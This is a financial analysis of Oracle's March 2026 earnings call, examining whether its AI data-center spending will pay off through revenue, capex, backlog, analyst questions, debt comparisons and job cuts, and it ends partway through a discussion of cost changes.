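# Oracle's March 2026 earnings call and the question of whether AI data centers pay

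## What Oracle reported on 10 March 2026

Oracle is an American technology company that became known for its databases, the software that banks, hospitals and governments use to keep their records. Larry Ellison, Bob Miner and Ed Oates founded it in 1977, and Ellison is still its executive chairman. For decades the company sold licenses to its database and to business programs for tasks like accounting and payroll, then charged customers a yearly fee for support. It now also fills data centers with servers and rents out the computing power, and several of the largest renters develop artificial intelligence.

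On 10 March 2026 Oracle published its results for the third quarter of the fiscal year ending 31 May 2026 (Q3 FY26), which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Revenue was $17.2 billion, and spending on servers, chips and other long-lived equipment was $18.6 billion. A company can spend more on equipment than it takes in from sales for a while, provided the equipment later earns enough to cover its own cost and the cost of financing it. On the call that followed, analysts wanted to know from Oracle's managers whether AI data centers will do that.

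### From licenses to data centers

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, divides its cloud business into applications and infrastructure. Cloud applications are programs that customers subscribe to and use over the internet. Through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), customers rent computing, storage, networking and database services, including access to GPUs, the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. Cloud revenue made up 37% of Oracle's total revenue in FY24, 43% in FY25 and 51% in FY26. Infrastructure revenue grew faster than applications revenue throughout this period, rising from 35% to 53% of cloud revenue.

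The two businesses have very different costs. Another copy of a database program costs Oracle next to nothing, but before Oracle can rent out a GPU, somebody has to buy the chip, find a building for it and connect the building to a lot of electricity. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is cash that a company spends on assets it will use for years.

Gerut (2026), in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt*, reported that Oracle's capex rose from $6.9 billion in FY24 to $21.2 billion in FY25. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business produces before capex, grew much more slowly, from $18.7 billion to $20.8 billion. Operating cash flow minus capex is free cash flow, the cash a company has left for dividends, debt repayment or anything else. Oracle's fell from almost $12 billion in FY24 to negative $394 million in FY25.

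In September 2025, Oracle (2025) reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year. The backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations or RPO, is contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet recognized, mostly because it has not yet delivered the service. People sometimes mistake this future revenue for spending. Safra Catz, then chief executive, attributed the jump to four contracts with three customers. Growth rates that Oracle published later imply a backlog of about $138 billion at the end of May 2025, so it grew by about $317 billion over the summer.

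Catz also forecast cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion in FY26, rising to $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion over the following four years. The final figure is about fourteen times the $10.2 billion earned in FY25, and she said most of the forecast revenue was already in the backlog. FY26 revenue came in on target at $18.1 billion, but the forecast calls for larger annual increases from FY27 on.

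Oracle needs that capacity in place before it can rent it out, and by December its spending was rising quickly. Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog grew by $68 billion in the quarter to November, to a total of $523 billion, with new commitments from Meta and NVIDIA. Capex for the quarter was about $12 billion, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts had expected. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle now expected to spend about $50 billion in FY26, $15 billion more than it had forecast in September.

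Oracle's operating cash flow of a little over $22 billion a year could not pay for that. On 1 February 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half by borrowing and half by selling shares and securities that convert into shares. Oracle said the money would build capacity for customers who had already signed contracts, including AMD, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI. Oracle also buys its GPUs from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA is both a supplier and a customer.

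By the time Oracle reported its March results, it had been making very large promises for six months. It had also raised its spending forecast by more than 40% and recently asked investors for cash.

### Revenue: where the growth came from

For Q3 FY26 Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $17.2 billion, up 22% on the same quarter a year earlier. Cloud revenue was $8.9 billion, up 44%. The growth was very uneven across the company:

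| Revenue, $ million | Q3 FY25 | Q3 FY26 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 2,652 | 4,888 | 2,236 | 84% |
| Cloud applications | 3,558 | 4,026 | 468 | 13% |
| Software licenses and support | 5,926 | 6,119 | 193 | 3% |
| Services | 1,291 | 1,443 | 152 | 12% |
| Hardware | 703 | 714 | 11 | 2% |
| Total | 14,130 | 17,190 | 3,060 | 22% |

Cloud infrastructure supplied 73% of the revenue increase. The rest of Oracle grew about 7%. The older support business, where customers pay each year to keep their software up to date, brought in $4,969 million, barely more than cloud infrastructure's $4,888 million. A year earlier, support revenue was nearly twice that of cloud infrastructure.

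Infrastructure (OCI) revenue comes from AI but also from ordinary computing, storage, and Oracle's rented database service, which grew 35% in the quarter. The release has no separate line for renting GPUs to AI developers, so it is hard to judge from the published accounts how well that business does.

Oracle called the quarter the first in over 15 years in which revenue (excluding acquisitions) and adjusted earnings per share both grew by 20% or more. The claim is true in US dollars, but the dollar had weakened over the year, which raises the dollar value of sales in other currencies. At constant exchange rates, revenue grew 18% and adjusted earnings per share grew 16%. Those are still good numbers for a company whose revenue grew 8% in FY25.

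### Profit, and two ways of counting it

Net income, the profit after all costs, interest and tax, was $3.7 billion, up 27%. Oracle also published a second, larger figure of $5.2 billion, labelled "non-GAAP". GAAP is the set of accounting rules that American companies must follow, and a non-GAAP figure is one that a company has adjusted by leaving certain costs out. Oracle left out four:

- $1,328 million of pay in the form of stock
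- $413 million for the declining book value of patents, customer lists and similar assets from past acquisitions
- $153 million of restructuring costs, chiefly severance
- $20 million of costs tied to acquisitions

After tax effects, the adjustment added $1.5 billion to profit. Companies say the practice gives a steadier view of the underlying business, and that argument has some merit for the acquisition items. Excluding stock-based pay is harder to justify, because it was by far the largest item and Oracle itself notes that the expense will recur. The company also bases part of its executives' pay on the non-GAAP measures. Newspapers compared the adjusted earnings per share, $1.79, with Wall Street's forecasts. Under the standard rules, earnings per share were $1.27.

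Neither profit figure isolates the data centers. The closest measure that can be calculated from the release is the whole company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing products and services but before research, sales, interest and tax. Providing cloud services and software, hardware and consulting cost Oracle $6.1 billion in Q3 FY26, leaving a gross margin of 65%, down from 70% a year earlier.

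Almost all of the increase in direct cost came from cloud and software, where costs rose 66% while revenue rose 24%. We would expect this if a company with a very profitable software business added a large rental business with thinner margins, but also if the rental business were bad. Oracle's overall margin doesn't show which is true, because it combines support contracts with GPU rentals.

Profit grew strongly despite the falling gross margin, mostly because Oracle's other costs barely rose. Revenue rose by $3.06 billion and direct costs by $1.9 billion, so gross profit rose by about $1.16 billion, or 12%. Sales and marketing costs fell, as did the charge for past acquisitions, while research and restructuring costs rose a little. Together, the costs below the gross profit line rose by only $57 million, and operating income (profit before interest and tax) rose 25%. Oracle can repeat this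 for some time, but it can't hold down its other costs indefinitely while the business grows by a fifth or a third each year.

### The cash sum

Oracle's profit looked healthy but its cash flow did not, because the two record spending at different times. Oracle pays for a server when it buys it, but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Only the share assigned to each year or quarter, called depreciation, reduces that period's profit. In Q3 FY26 depreciation was $2.2 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, while capex was more than eight times as large as depreciation.

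Oracle publishes its cash flows as running totals for the fiscal year. The figures for the quarter alone are therefore the nine-month totals to February, from the March release, minus the six-month totals to November, from the December release.

| Cash, $ million | Nine months to 28 February 2026 | Six months to 30 November 2025 | Q3 FY26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 17,357 | 10,206 | 7,151 |
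| Capital expenditure | 39,170 | 20,535 | 18,635 |
| Free cash flow | −21,813 | −10,329 | −11,484 |

In three months, Oracle's operations generated $7.15 billion of cash and the company spent $18.64 billion on equipment, leaving a shortfall of $11.48 billion. In the same quarter a year earlier, it had a surplus of $71 million. Operating cash flow had grown by about a fifth since then, while equipment spending had more than tripled.

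Over the twelve months to February, the shortfall was $24.7 billion. Gerut (2026) put this figure beside the revenue growth in the headline of *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*. Oracle did not run short of money, because the February financing had already brought in $30 billion, and its cash doubled during the quarter to $38.5 billion.

A shortfall of this size doesn't by itself show whether the data centers will be profitable. A company building data centers has large negative free cash flow for the first few years, whether or not they eventually earn back their cost. Whether they do depends on how much revenue each dollar of finished equipment brings in, how much of that revenue goes to running costs, and how long the equipment lasts. The book value of Oracle's property and equipment rose from $43.5 billion to $83.6 billion in nine months, so a large part of what it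 owned in February was too new to have earned much.

Depreciation has a similar lag. The $2.2 billion charge in Q3 FY26 mainly reflects equipment Oracle had bought and put to use earlier. The $18.6 billion it spent in the quarter will reduce profit later, over several years, and Oracle will need revenue from that equipment in time to cover the depreciation.

### The forecasts

In March, Oracle kept its FY26 forecasts of $67 billion in revenue and $50 billion in capex. It raised its FY27 revenue forecast to $90 billion.

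The second of these would require revenue to grow 34%, from $67 billion to $90 billion. That is double the growth rate for FY26, when revenue of $67 billion would be up about 17% on the year before. Cloud infrastructure would have to supply most of the increase, since nothing else at Oracle was growing nearly as fast. Oracle's explanation was that demand for AI computing continued to grow faster than supply. If that is right, the speed of construction is the main limit on revenue.

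Oracle forecast higher revenue for FY27 but gave no forecast for that year's capex. Doug Kehring, the finance chief, said that the company would return to the subject at the end of the fiscal year, Gerut reported.

In June Oracle (2026) reported FY26 revenue of $67.4 billion, slightly above its forecast. Operating cash flow was $32.0 billion and free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, which implies capex of about $55.7 billion, about 11% over the forecast. By the March release, capex for the first nine months had already reached $39.2 billion, so keeping to the $50 billion forecast would have meant cutting quarterly capex from $18.6 billion to less than $11 billion.

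In September, after a first quarter with revenue of $19.3 billion, Oracle (2026) changed its FY27 revenue forecast to "at least $90 billion". To reach that, revenue has to average about $23.6 billion over the remaining three quarters, well above any quarter the company has yet reported. Cloud infrastructure revenue had by then more than doubled in a year, however.

### What the backlog measures

Oracle reported a backlog of $553 billion, up 325% from a year earlier and up $29 billion during the quarter.

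The yearly percentage gives a misleading idea of the pace. The backlog grew by some $423 billion over the year, from about $130 billion in February 2025, but roughly three quarters of that increase came between June and August 2025. The next two quarters added $68 billion and then $29 billion. These are net figures, because new contracts add to the backlog while it shrinks as Oracle delivers services and recognizes the revenue. The company therefore has to keep signing contracts just to hold the backlog level. The latest increase of $29 billion is small compared with that summer's, but it would have been extraordinary for Oracle in any quarter before then.

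Most of the March increase also came from a different sort of contract, in which the customer either pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the GPUs, or buys the GPUs itself and hands them to Oracle to house and run. Oracle's managers call the second arrangement "bring your own hardware." Oracle said it did not expect to need extra funds for these contracts.

Oracle's $553 billion backlog equals about six years of revenue for the entire company at the $90 billion a year forecast for FY27. Few businesses have six years of sales under contract, and the backlog is strong evidence that customers want what Oracle is building, or at least wanted it enough to sign.

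Six years' worth of revenue does not mean that it arrives evenly over six years. Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly filing for the period to August 2025, has a timetable for the backlog as it then stood. Here it is with the percentages turned into dollars:

| When Oracle expected to recognize the revenue | Share of the $455.3 billion | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 10% | $46 billion |
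| Months 13 to 36 | 25% | $114 billion |
| Months 37 to 60 | 34% | $155 billion |
| After five years | 31% | $141 billion |

Almost two thirds of the money was due more than three years out. Oracle must finish the data centers before it can collect most of it, and the customers must still be able and willing to pay. This is a bigger worry for Oracle than it would be for a software company with thousands of clients renewing support contracts, because a handful of contracts account for so much of the total.

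The backlog also doesn't show costs. If a customer agrees to pay Oracle $10 billion over five years for computing power, the backlog rises by $10 billion on the day of signing. Oracle makes $3 billion if the chips, buildings, electricity and interest cost $7 billion, and loses $1 billion if they cost $11 billion, but the backlog is the same either way. A company could even increase its backlog fastest by charging too little. The March figures show no sign that Oracle did this, but they don't rule it out. Ruling it out would require knowing the margin on the contracts, which the analysts asked about first.

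## What the analysts asked and how Oracle made its case

On an earnings call, a company's managers discuss its latest results and then take questions, mostly from analysts at banks and brokers who advise investors on its shares. Larry Ellison, Doug Kehring and the co-chief executives, Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia, spoke for Oracle on the 10 March call. Magouyrk spoke mainly about infrastructure and Sicilia about applications.

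Kehring kept his remarks short. Oracle had put its forecasts in the press release this time instead of reading them out, so the two chief executives had more time to argue for the strategy. The moderator then asked analysts to limit themselves to one question each. According to the transcript, AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*, DiFucci went first, and he and Moerdler each asked two.

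| Analyst | Firm | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| John DiFucci | Guggenheim | Whether AI infrastructure wins business for Oracle's other products; capex in FY27 |
| Mark Murphy | JPMorgan | Where to put data centers |
| Siti Panigrahi | Mizuho | How companies use AI on their private data |
| Mark Moerdler | Bernstein | The value AI data centers create, given the cost of building and financing them; cloud services for governments |
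| Raimo Lenschow | Barclays | Whether AI will kill packaged software |
| Brad Zelnick | Deutsche Bank | AI agents |

Only Moerdler asked directly what the data centers would return. DiFucci was the only one to ask what Oracle would spend on them next, though he had begun by saying he would leave AI infrastructure to the others.

Investors still seemed worried, although analysts asked few questions about money. Five months earlier, Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025) described doubts about profitability that Oracle had tried to settle at a meeting for analysts in Las Vegas. Shortly before the March results, Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, told Gerut that investors wanted evidence that capex was turning into revenue growth, wider margins and return on invested capital. Return on invested capital is a year's operating profit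 after tax, divided by the money put into the project. On the call, Oracle said a lot about revenue and something about margins, but gave no figure for return on invested capital.

### The case for building

Magouyrk began by saying that revenue from AI infrastructure had grown 243% in a year, though he didn't give the dollar amount. He said customers wanted more GPUs and more ordinary processors than Oracle could supply, and cited the $553 billion backlog as proof. In the press release, Oracle added that some of the largest buyers of AI computing had recently become much stronger financially, and that it would "comfortably meet and likely exceed" its growth forecast for FY27. Oracle didn't name the buyers or explain whether their finances had improved because of sales or money from investors, which affects how long they can keep paying.

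Oracle also signs customers before it builds the capacity they will use, which reduces the risk that the capacity will sit empty. Magouyrk described the company's checks on the previous call, in December. According to AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Oracle reviews land, power, chips, construction labor, engineers, the capital required and the expected profit, and accepts a contract only when all of these are in place.

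Kehring said on the same call that Oracle leases its land, buildings and power, and that it pays nothing on a lease until the completed data center and its utilities are ready. Oracle buys the equipment late in the process, so if construction goes to plan, little time passes between its largest payments and its first revenue from a site.

If a customer leaves anyway, Oracle can give its machines to another. Magouyrk said in December that Oracle had more than 700 AI customers and could prepare a used computer for a new customer in less than an hour, according to CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings*. This is an advantage over a factory that makes one part for one carmaker. But it only helps while other customers want the capacity, and it's much easier to find a new customer for a few hundred GPUs than for a whole campus.

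Magouyrk also addressed why Oracle's margins are falling if its data centers are profitable. He gave the example of a data center with four halls, the large rooms that hold the servers. When Oracle finishes one hall and hands it to the customer, that hall makes money, but the other three are still under construction and bring in nothing. The site's overall profitability is poor at first and improves as the remaining halls open. Oracle was building at many sites at once, and Magouyrk called this phase of very fast growth "the only drag on profitability," Gerut reported.

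The argument makes sense, but it doesn't quite fit Kehring's account from December. If Oracle pays no rent until a building is complete and buys the equipment late, an unfinished building shouldn't cost it much. Most of the drag on profits would have to come after Oracle takes over the building, when it is paying for rent, power, staff and equipment but the customer isn't yet paying for the machines. Oracle could raise its profits quickly by shortening that period. If the drag stayed large even as installation got faster, we would have to look for another cause.

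Magouyrk was also optimistic because customers in AI data centers need storage, ordinary computing, security products and load balancing (which spreads work across machines) as well as GPUs. He estimated that 10% to 20% of their spending goes to these other services. He said Oracle's margins are higher on them but didn't say by how much.

Oracle also argued that it had found ways to grow without spending its own cash. Since the December call, it had signed more than $29 billion of contracts in which customers pay up front or bring their own GPUs, and Magouyrk said it could keep expanding on those terms without negative cash flow.

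This $29 billion is different from the $29 billion by which the backlog grew in the quarter. Magouyrk was counting new contracts of a particular kind, and he said Oracle had signed other deals as well, whereas the backlog figure is net of recognized revenue. The contracts he counted come to about 5% of the total backlog. Nearly all the rest dates from before Oracle began signing on these terms, so the new contracts can slow the growth in the money Oracle needs, but they do little to reduce what it needs for the data centers it had already promised to equip.

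### How fast Oracle was building

The best evidence on the call was about construction. The industry measures a data center by the electric power it can draw. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Magouyrk said that Oracle had handed over more than 400 megawatts to customers in Q3 FY26, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule. Oracle had also secured more than 10 gigawatts of power and data-center capacity through partners, and this was due to come online over the following three years. The partners had funded more than 90% of it and planned to fund the rest that month.

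He also gave figures for the steps in between. Oracle had tripled its manufacturing sites in a year and quadrupled its output of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Over several months, it had cut the time from a rack's delivery to the first revenue by 60%. The last figure is the most interesting because it covers part of the expensive period when Oracle has the equipment but no income from it. Magouyrk didn't give the original time, though, and a cut from ten months to four would improve the economics of the business far more than a cut from ten weeks to four.

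In October, Brad Sills of Bank of America had called the speed at which Oracle could supply data centers the main question, Fortune reported. The delivery figures were a decent answer to him, but they contain less acceleration than one might think. Oracle had handed over close to 400 megawatts in the previous quarter too. And 10 gigawatts in three years comes to about 830 megawatts a quarter, roughly double the March rate. (The comparison is rough, since a partner can have a site ready some time before Oracle has filled it with working machines.)

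Deliveries since then have been uneven. In June Magouyrk said that about 1 gigawatt would come online in the quarter to August, nearly as much as in all of FY26 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By 10 September Oracle had delivered 850 megawatts since the end of May, which he said was almost three times the total for the previous quarter (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). This implies that deliveries fell to around 300 megawatts in the quarter after the March call, then jumped. The 850 megawatts was somewhat short of the June plan but close to the quarterly pace needed to deliver 10 gigawatts in three years. In March, Oracle had not yet shown that it could deliver at that pace for even one quarter.

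### Moerdler's question about value

None of this settles whether the data centers are worth building. Moerdler asked the managers how comfortable they were with the value Oracle was creating, given the costs of building the AI data centers and raising the capital to fund them.

In finance, a project creates value if it earns more than its investors could expect from another investment with similar risk. The cost of capital combines the interest lenders charge and the return shareholders expect. A data center can therefore make an accounting profit every year and still be a bad use of the money.

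Magouyrk answered that Oracle's earlier guidance to investors, a gross margin of 30% to 40% on the GPUs themselves, still held. Earlier in the call he had put the gross margin on the AI capacity delivered that quarter at 32%, and he expected that figure to rise as Oracle spent less on networking, hardware and power. He also pointed to adjacent services and to the databases that Oracle runs inside other companies' clouds, which earn 60% to 80%. He finished with the four halls, which he said people who worry about profitability may not understand.

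This was useful because investors couldn't have worked out a margin for AI capacity from the published accounts. But it left out the cost of capital, which was half of Moerdler's question.

A hypothetical example shows why the omission matters. Two data centers each bring in $1 billion a year at a 32% gross margin, which leaves each with $320 million after direct costs. One cost $3 billion to build and equip, and the other cost $5 billion. If capital costs 6% a year, that comes to $180 million a year for the first and $300 million for the second. The first then has $140 million left and the second $20 million, before research, sales and tax. To judge value from the margin, Moerdler would have needed to know how much Oracle invests per dollar of revenue and what it pays for that capital, and Magouyrk gave him neither figure.

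The database margins don't tell us much about whether the AI data centers pay either, because a fast-growing database business can raise the average margin of Oracle's cloud infrastructure while the data centers earn exactly what they did before. Magouyrk argued that the two are connected because better AI models push companies to move their most valuable data into the cloud, where Oracle can sell them a database service. Some of the database profit might then count as a return on AI. But better models would have this effect whether or not Oracle owned the GPUs that trained them, and nobody on the call tried to estimate how much of the database growth depended on Oracle's own data centers.

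Most of the sites were unfinished, so it would be unfair to expect a measured return from them. Oracle could have given a forecast, however, and three months later it did. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reported that Hilary Maxson, whom Oracle had hired as chief financial officer in April, expected a steady-state return on invested capital in the high-20% range. In Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, she applies this figure to large projects after their revenue has fully ramped up. A forecast of this type would have answered Moerdler's question, though Maxson described hers as a rough calculation.

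### DiFucci's question about next year's spending

DiFucci asked whether Oracle could say anything about its capital spending for FY27. Kehring said the company would give a figure after the end of the fiscal year.

In the meantime, he suggested thinking of it as "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle." In other words, capex might rise a lot without Oracle having to find all of the cash, because customers would put up some of it. He added that Oracle remained committed to an investment-grade credit rating, which indicates a fairly low risk of default, and to its $50 billion limit on fundraising in calendar 2026.

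Oracle raised its FY27 revenue forecast that afternoon in March but did not forecast its spending for the same year. Companies often wait until the end of their fiscal year to do that, but the delay was awkward because Oracle's managers must have had some idea of how much equipment the higher revenue would require. Investors had to wait until June, when Maxson forecast spending of about $70 billion after customer prepayments and timing effects, or $90 billion to $95 billion before them.

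Kehring's point about uncoupling was correct for the contracts it described, but Kehring didn't say what share of next year's equipment those contracts would cover. Investors in March needed that figure to estimate Oracle's borrowing for the year.

### Software, customers and the rest of Oracle

The other questions were mostly about products. They still bear on whether the data centers pay, because Oracle's case relies partly on what AI does for the rest of the company.

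DiFucci first asked about what Oracle calls the "halo effect," the idea that AI infrastructure brings in business for its other products. He had heard that Oracle's salespeople were seeing more interest in ordinary cloud services. Sicilia agreed. He said that AI developers train their models on Oracle's infrastructure, which helps Oracle build those models into its own applications, and that customers who move to Oracle's cloud save money they can spend on larger projects. He also said that governments and companies that want to keep their data under national control were showing more interest, since Oracle can install a complete version of its cloud on as few as three racks.

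If the halo is large, the data centers are worth more to Oracle than their own margins suggest. The applications figures don't show a large halo so far. Cloud applications revenue grew 11% at constant exchange rates in Q3 FY26, the same as in the quarter before. Sicilia argued that growth was about to speed up because deferred revenue, the money Oracle has billed for services it hasn't yet delivered, was up 14%. Over the next two quarters, applications revenue grew by about 10%. The databases in other companies' clouds are a better candidate for a halo effect. Their revenue rose 531%, but Oracle didn't publish the dollar amount, so it's hard to know how much that growth is worth.

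Murphy got the most complete answer of the call. He asked where Oracle should locate data centers as its customers do more inference, which means running a finished model to respond to requests. Training can happen anywhere because no user is waiting for a reply. If inference had to happen near users, Oracle's large campuses might become less valuable as demand shifted toward inference.

Magouyrk replied that distance hardly matters, and that a data center in Wyoming could serve a user in New York without a problem. He is surely right for most purposes. A signal can make the round trip through optical fiber in about 30 milliseconds, while a model often needs several seconds to write its answer. Oracle can therefore build where land and power are plentiful. He said most of the delay comes from the type of chip, and that new designs from companies like Cerebras would reduce it. This is a little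 awkward for Oracle, which is buying billions of dollars' worth of today's GPUs, although Magouyrk had said earlier that it would offer the new designs as well.

Magouyrk told Panigrahi that many people in the industry once expected ordinary companies to train their own large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, but that this mostly hasn't happened. Companies prefer to connect the best existing models privately to their own data, he said. If he's right, demand for training capacity has to come mainly from the relatively few companies that develop the leading models. A bank or an airline would add to Oracle's AI revenue indirectly, by using one of those models or by moving its data into an Oracle database. Panigrahi also asked how confident Oracle was in the database growth it had talked about in October. Magouyrk described strong demand and fast growth but didn't give a number.

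Lenschow raised the fear that customers will use AI to write their own programs and stop paying for packaged software. Applications, licenses and support brought in about $10 billion of Oracle's revenue in the quarter, and Oracle relies on that business while it builds the data centers. Sicilia had already rejected the idea in his opening remarks, saying that AI coding tools would be a threat if Oracle weren't adopting them, but that it was adopting them quickly. Gerut reported that Ellison said the "Saaspocalypse" would happen to other companies. Oracle also has some protection, because AI good enough to replace its applications would need a great deal of computing power, and Oracle would be renting out some of it.

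Zelnick asked about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. On Oracle's other calls he asked about money. In December he asked how much Oracle would have to raise, and Magouyrk said it would be less, perhaps substantially less, than the $100 billion or more that some analysts were forecasting. In June Maxson gave the return forecast in response to a question from Zelnick. In September he asked when Oracle's free cash flow would turn positive again. Maxson said that each project generates a lot of cash soon after it ramps up, but she wouldn't give a date for the company as a whole.

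## The doubters' case: Computer Weekly, job cuts and the share price

Computer Weekly is a British trade magazine for people who run corporate IT departments. Its article *Oracle cost-cutting points to AI infrastructure gamble* covers the March call and contains most of the case against the spending, along with a serious error about Oracle's backlog.

Computer Weekly takes the analysts' questions as a sign that investors doubt AI data centers will earn a return. Oracle was nevertheless borrowing and selling shares to build more of them and, according to Bloomberg, planning to cut thousands of jobs. The magazine argues that cloud providers are relying on IT and business leaders to cover the cost. Many of those customers aren't gaining much from AI yet, and the magazine cites the research firm Gartner, which found that more than half of the deployments it studied returned less than expected.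 The article ends by advising readers to be realistic about their AI spending. If enough of them follow that advice, cloud providers will find it harder to recover their costs.

The analysts' questions are weak support for the claim about investors, since only Moerdler's was about returns. Oracle's share price was better evidence. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reported that before the March results the shares had fallen more than 50% from their September high, as investors worried about debt and returns.

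The argument about business customers is sound but leaves out a step. Oracle's large AI customers owe it money whether or not a bank profits from using a chatbot. Disappointed businesses would hurt Oracle later, because AI developers would earn less and could afford to pay Oracle less. Some of these customers, such as Meta and TikTok, also earn money from advertising.

### The $533 billion error

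Computer Weekly wrote that Oracle was "committed to spending $533bn on AI infrastructure" to meet its remaining performance obligations, which it described as the computing capacity Oracle would need to fulfil its contracts. The figure was actually $553 billion, and it was revenue that customers had contracted to pay Oracle. (The magazine also misspelled Mike Sicilia's surname as "Cecilia," which does less damage.)

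The mistake makes Oracle look far more reckless than it was. A company with $67 billion in annual revenue would be in serious trouble if it had promised to spend eight times that amount with no matching income.

Fulfilling the contracts will still be very expensive. If the whole backlog earned the 30% to 40% gross margin that Magouyrk gave for GPUs, Oracle's direct costs would be $330 billion to $390 billion over the life of the contracts, leaving $165 billion to $220 billion for research, sales, interest, tax and profit. The direct costs would include rent, power and staff as well as equipment. This estimate is rough because part of the backlog is for software and other services with higher margins.

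Much of the magazine's argument still holds after the correction. Oracle has to spend hundreds of billions of dollars before it can collect all of the contracted revenue, and it was already spending more than its operations brought in. But because Oracle has contracted revenue to set against this spending, doubters have to argue either that the contracts are less profitable than Oracle expects or that some of the customers won't pay.

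### Debt and the telecom boom

Computer Weekly quotes a warning about $1.5 trillion of AI-related debt to show that the risk extends beyond Oracle, and attributes the figures to UBS and JP Morgan. The warning comes from *Record-Breaking AI-Related Debt Issuance in 2025* (2025), an article by Mellon, an investment firm in the BNY group.

In the original, $1.5 trillion is the amount that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan thought technology companies might need to borrow over the next few years, though a reader could easily think that companies already owed it. UBS forecast up to $900 billion in new debt from companies worldwide in 2026. Cresset's *The AI Debt Wave* (2026) describes JPMorgan's estimate as up to $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, or about $300 billion a year. Mellon put the 2025 borrowing of the large cloud companies, including Oracle, at about $121 billion by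 December, with more than $90 billion of that raised in just three months.

Mellon saw parallels with the "dot-com and telecom buildouts" if returns on the new infrastructure disappoint. The telecom boom is the better comparison because telecom companies borrowed heavily. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, pointed out that dot-com companies had little debt because they raised their money from shareholders and venture capital (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that credit investors were thinking back to the early 2000s, after telecom companies had arguably built and borrowed too much.

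Those companies laid fiber-optic cable for internet traffic they expected. Traffic grew, but for years there was far more cable than anyone needed, prices collapsed, and some of the builders couldn't repay their lenders. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

Oracle is safer in one respect than the companies that laid fiber in 1999, because it signs up customers before it builds. But it can't wait as long for demand as they could. Their fiber was still useful when demand caught up, while a GPU that sits idle for several years loses much of its value.

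Oracle also has less room for error than the larger cloud companies. Shay Boloor of the research firm Futurum Equities told Fortune that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for their data centers out of profits but borrow because it is cheaper and simpler. Oracle's operations did not produce enough cash to pay for its data centers.

### The job cuts

The Bloomberg report, *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, 2026), appeared on 5 March, five days before the results. It described the cuts as part of Oracle's effort to manage its cash while it expanded its data centers. *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (Babu, 2026) summarized the report for Reuters. The cuts would affect divisions across the company and go further than Oracle's usual rolling layoffs, and some would be in types of job that Oracle expected to need less because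 of AI. Oracle had also told staff that it would review many open positions in its cloud division, effectively slowing or freezing hiring there. Oracle declined to comment.

Five days later, Oracle said in its results release that it was reorganizing product development into smaller groups because AI models had become so good at writing code. It said these groups could build "more software in less time with fewer people." Oracle gave no number for job losses and did not mention a shortage of cash.

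Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the results that Oracle expected its 2026 restructuring plan to cost up to $1.6 billion, mostly in severance, and had already recognized about $826 million. Restructuring charges in Q3 FY26 were a fairly modest $153 million, bringing the nine-month total to $961 million.

The largest charges came after the March call. In the following quarter, Oracle (2026) recorded $823 million for restructuring and related items, ten times the amount a year earlier. Restructuring costs for all of FY26 were $1.78 billion, up from $299 million in FY25.

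At the end of May 2026 Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees, down 21,000, or 13%, from 162,000 a year earlier. In March, FOX 13 Seattle's *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs* (2026) had cited a forecast by the magazine CIO that Oracle might cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. The fall was at the low end of that range, but it is a net figure that includes voluntary departures and hiring, so it isn't a count of layoffs.

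Stan (2026) reported in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* that the deepest cuts were at Oracle Health, the medical-records business that Oracle built on its $28.3 billion purchase of Cerner. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 people lost their jobs there. Older software operations and sales teams also lost many staff, while most teams working on cloud infrastructure and AI kept theirs and some grew.

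Oracle cut more jobs in September 2026. Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by self-identified former employees and found cuts in engineering, customer support, NetSuite (Oracle's software for smaller companies), Cerner and, this time, cloud infrastructure. Oracle did not disclose how many people it laid off, and it kept hiring for AI and data-center jobs, according to Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*.

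### Efficiency or cash?

Oracle's explanation has some support in its annual report, which said that its use of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." Stan considered this an unusually candid admission for a securities filing. But the sentence follows a list of other reasons for adjusting the workforce, including changes in products, management and strategy, and Oracle didn't say how many jobs AI had replaced. It also said that most of the restructuring was meant to support its emphasis on cloud products, and that it had reinvested some of the savings in them.

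Stan cites a report that AI agents took over the work of one Austin team of 47 database administrators, which is the most concrete example of replacement but a small one.

If better coding tools were the main cause, research and development should show the largest savings. The accounts show something else:

| Change from a year earlier | Sales and marketing costs | Research and development costs |
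|---|---|---|
| FY26 | −4% | +4% |
| Q4 FY26 | −10% | −2% |
| Q1 FY27 | −12% | −4% |

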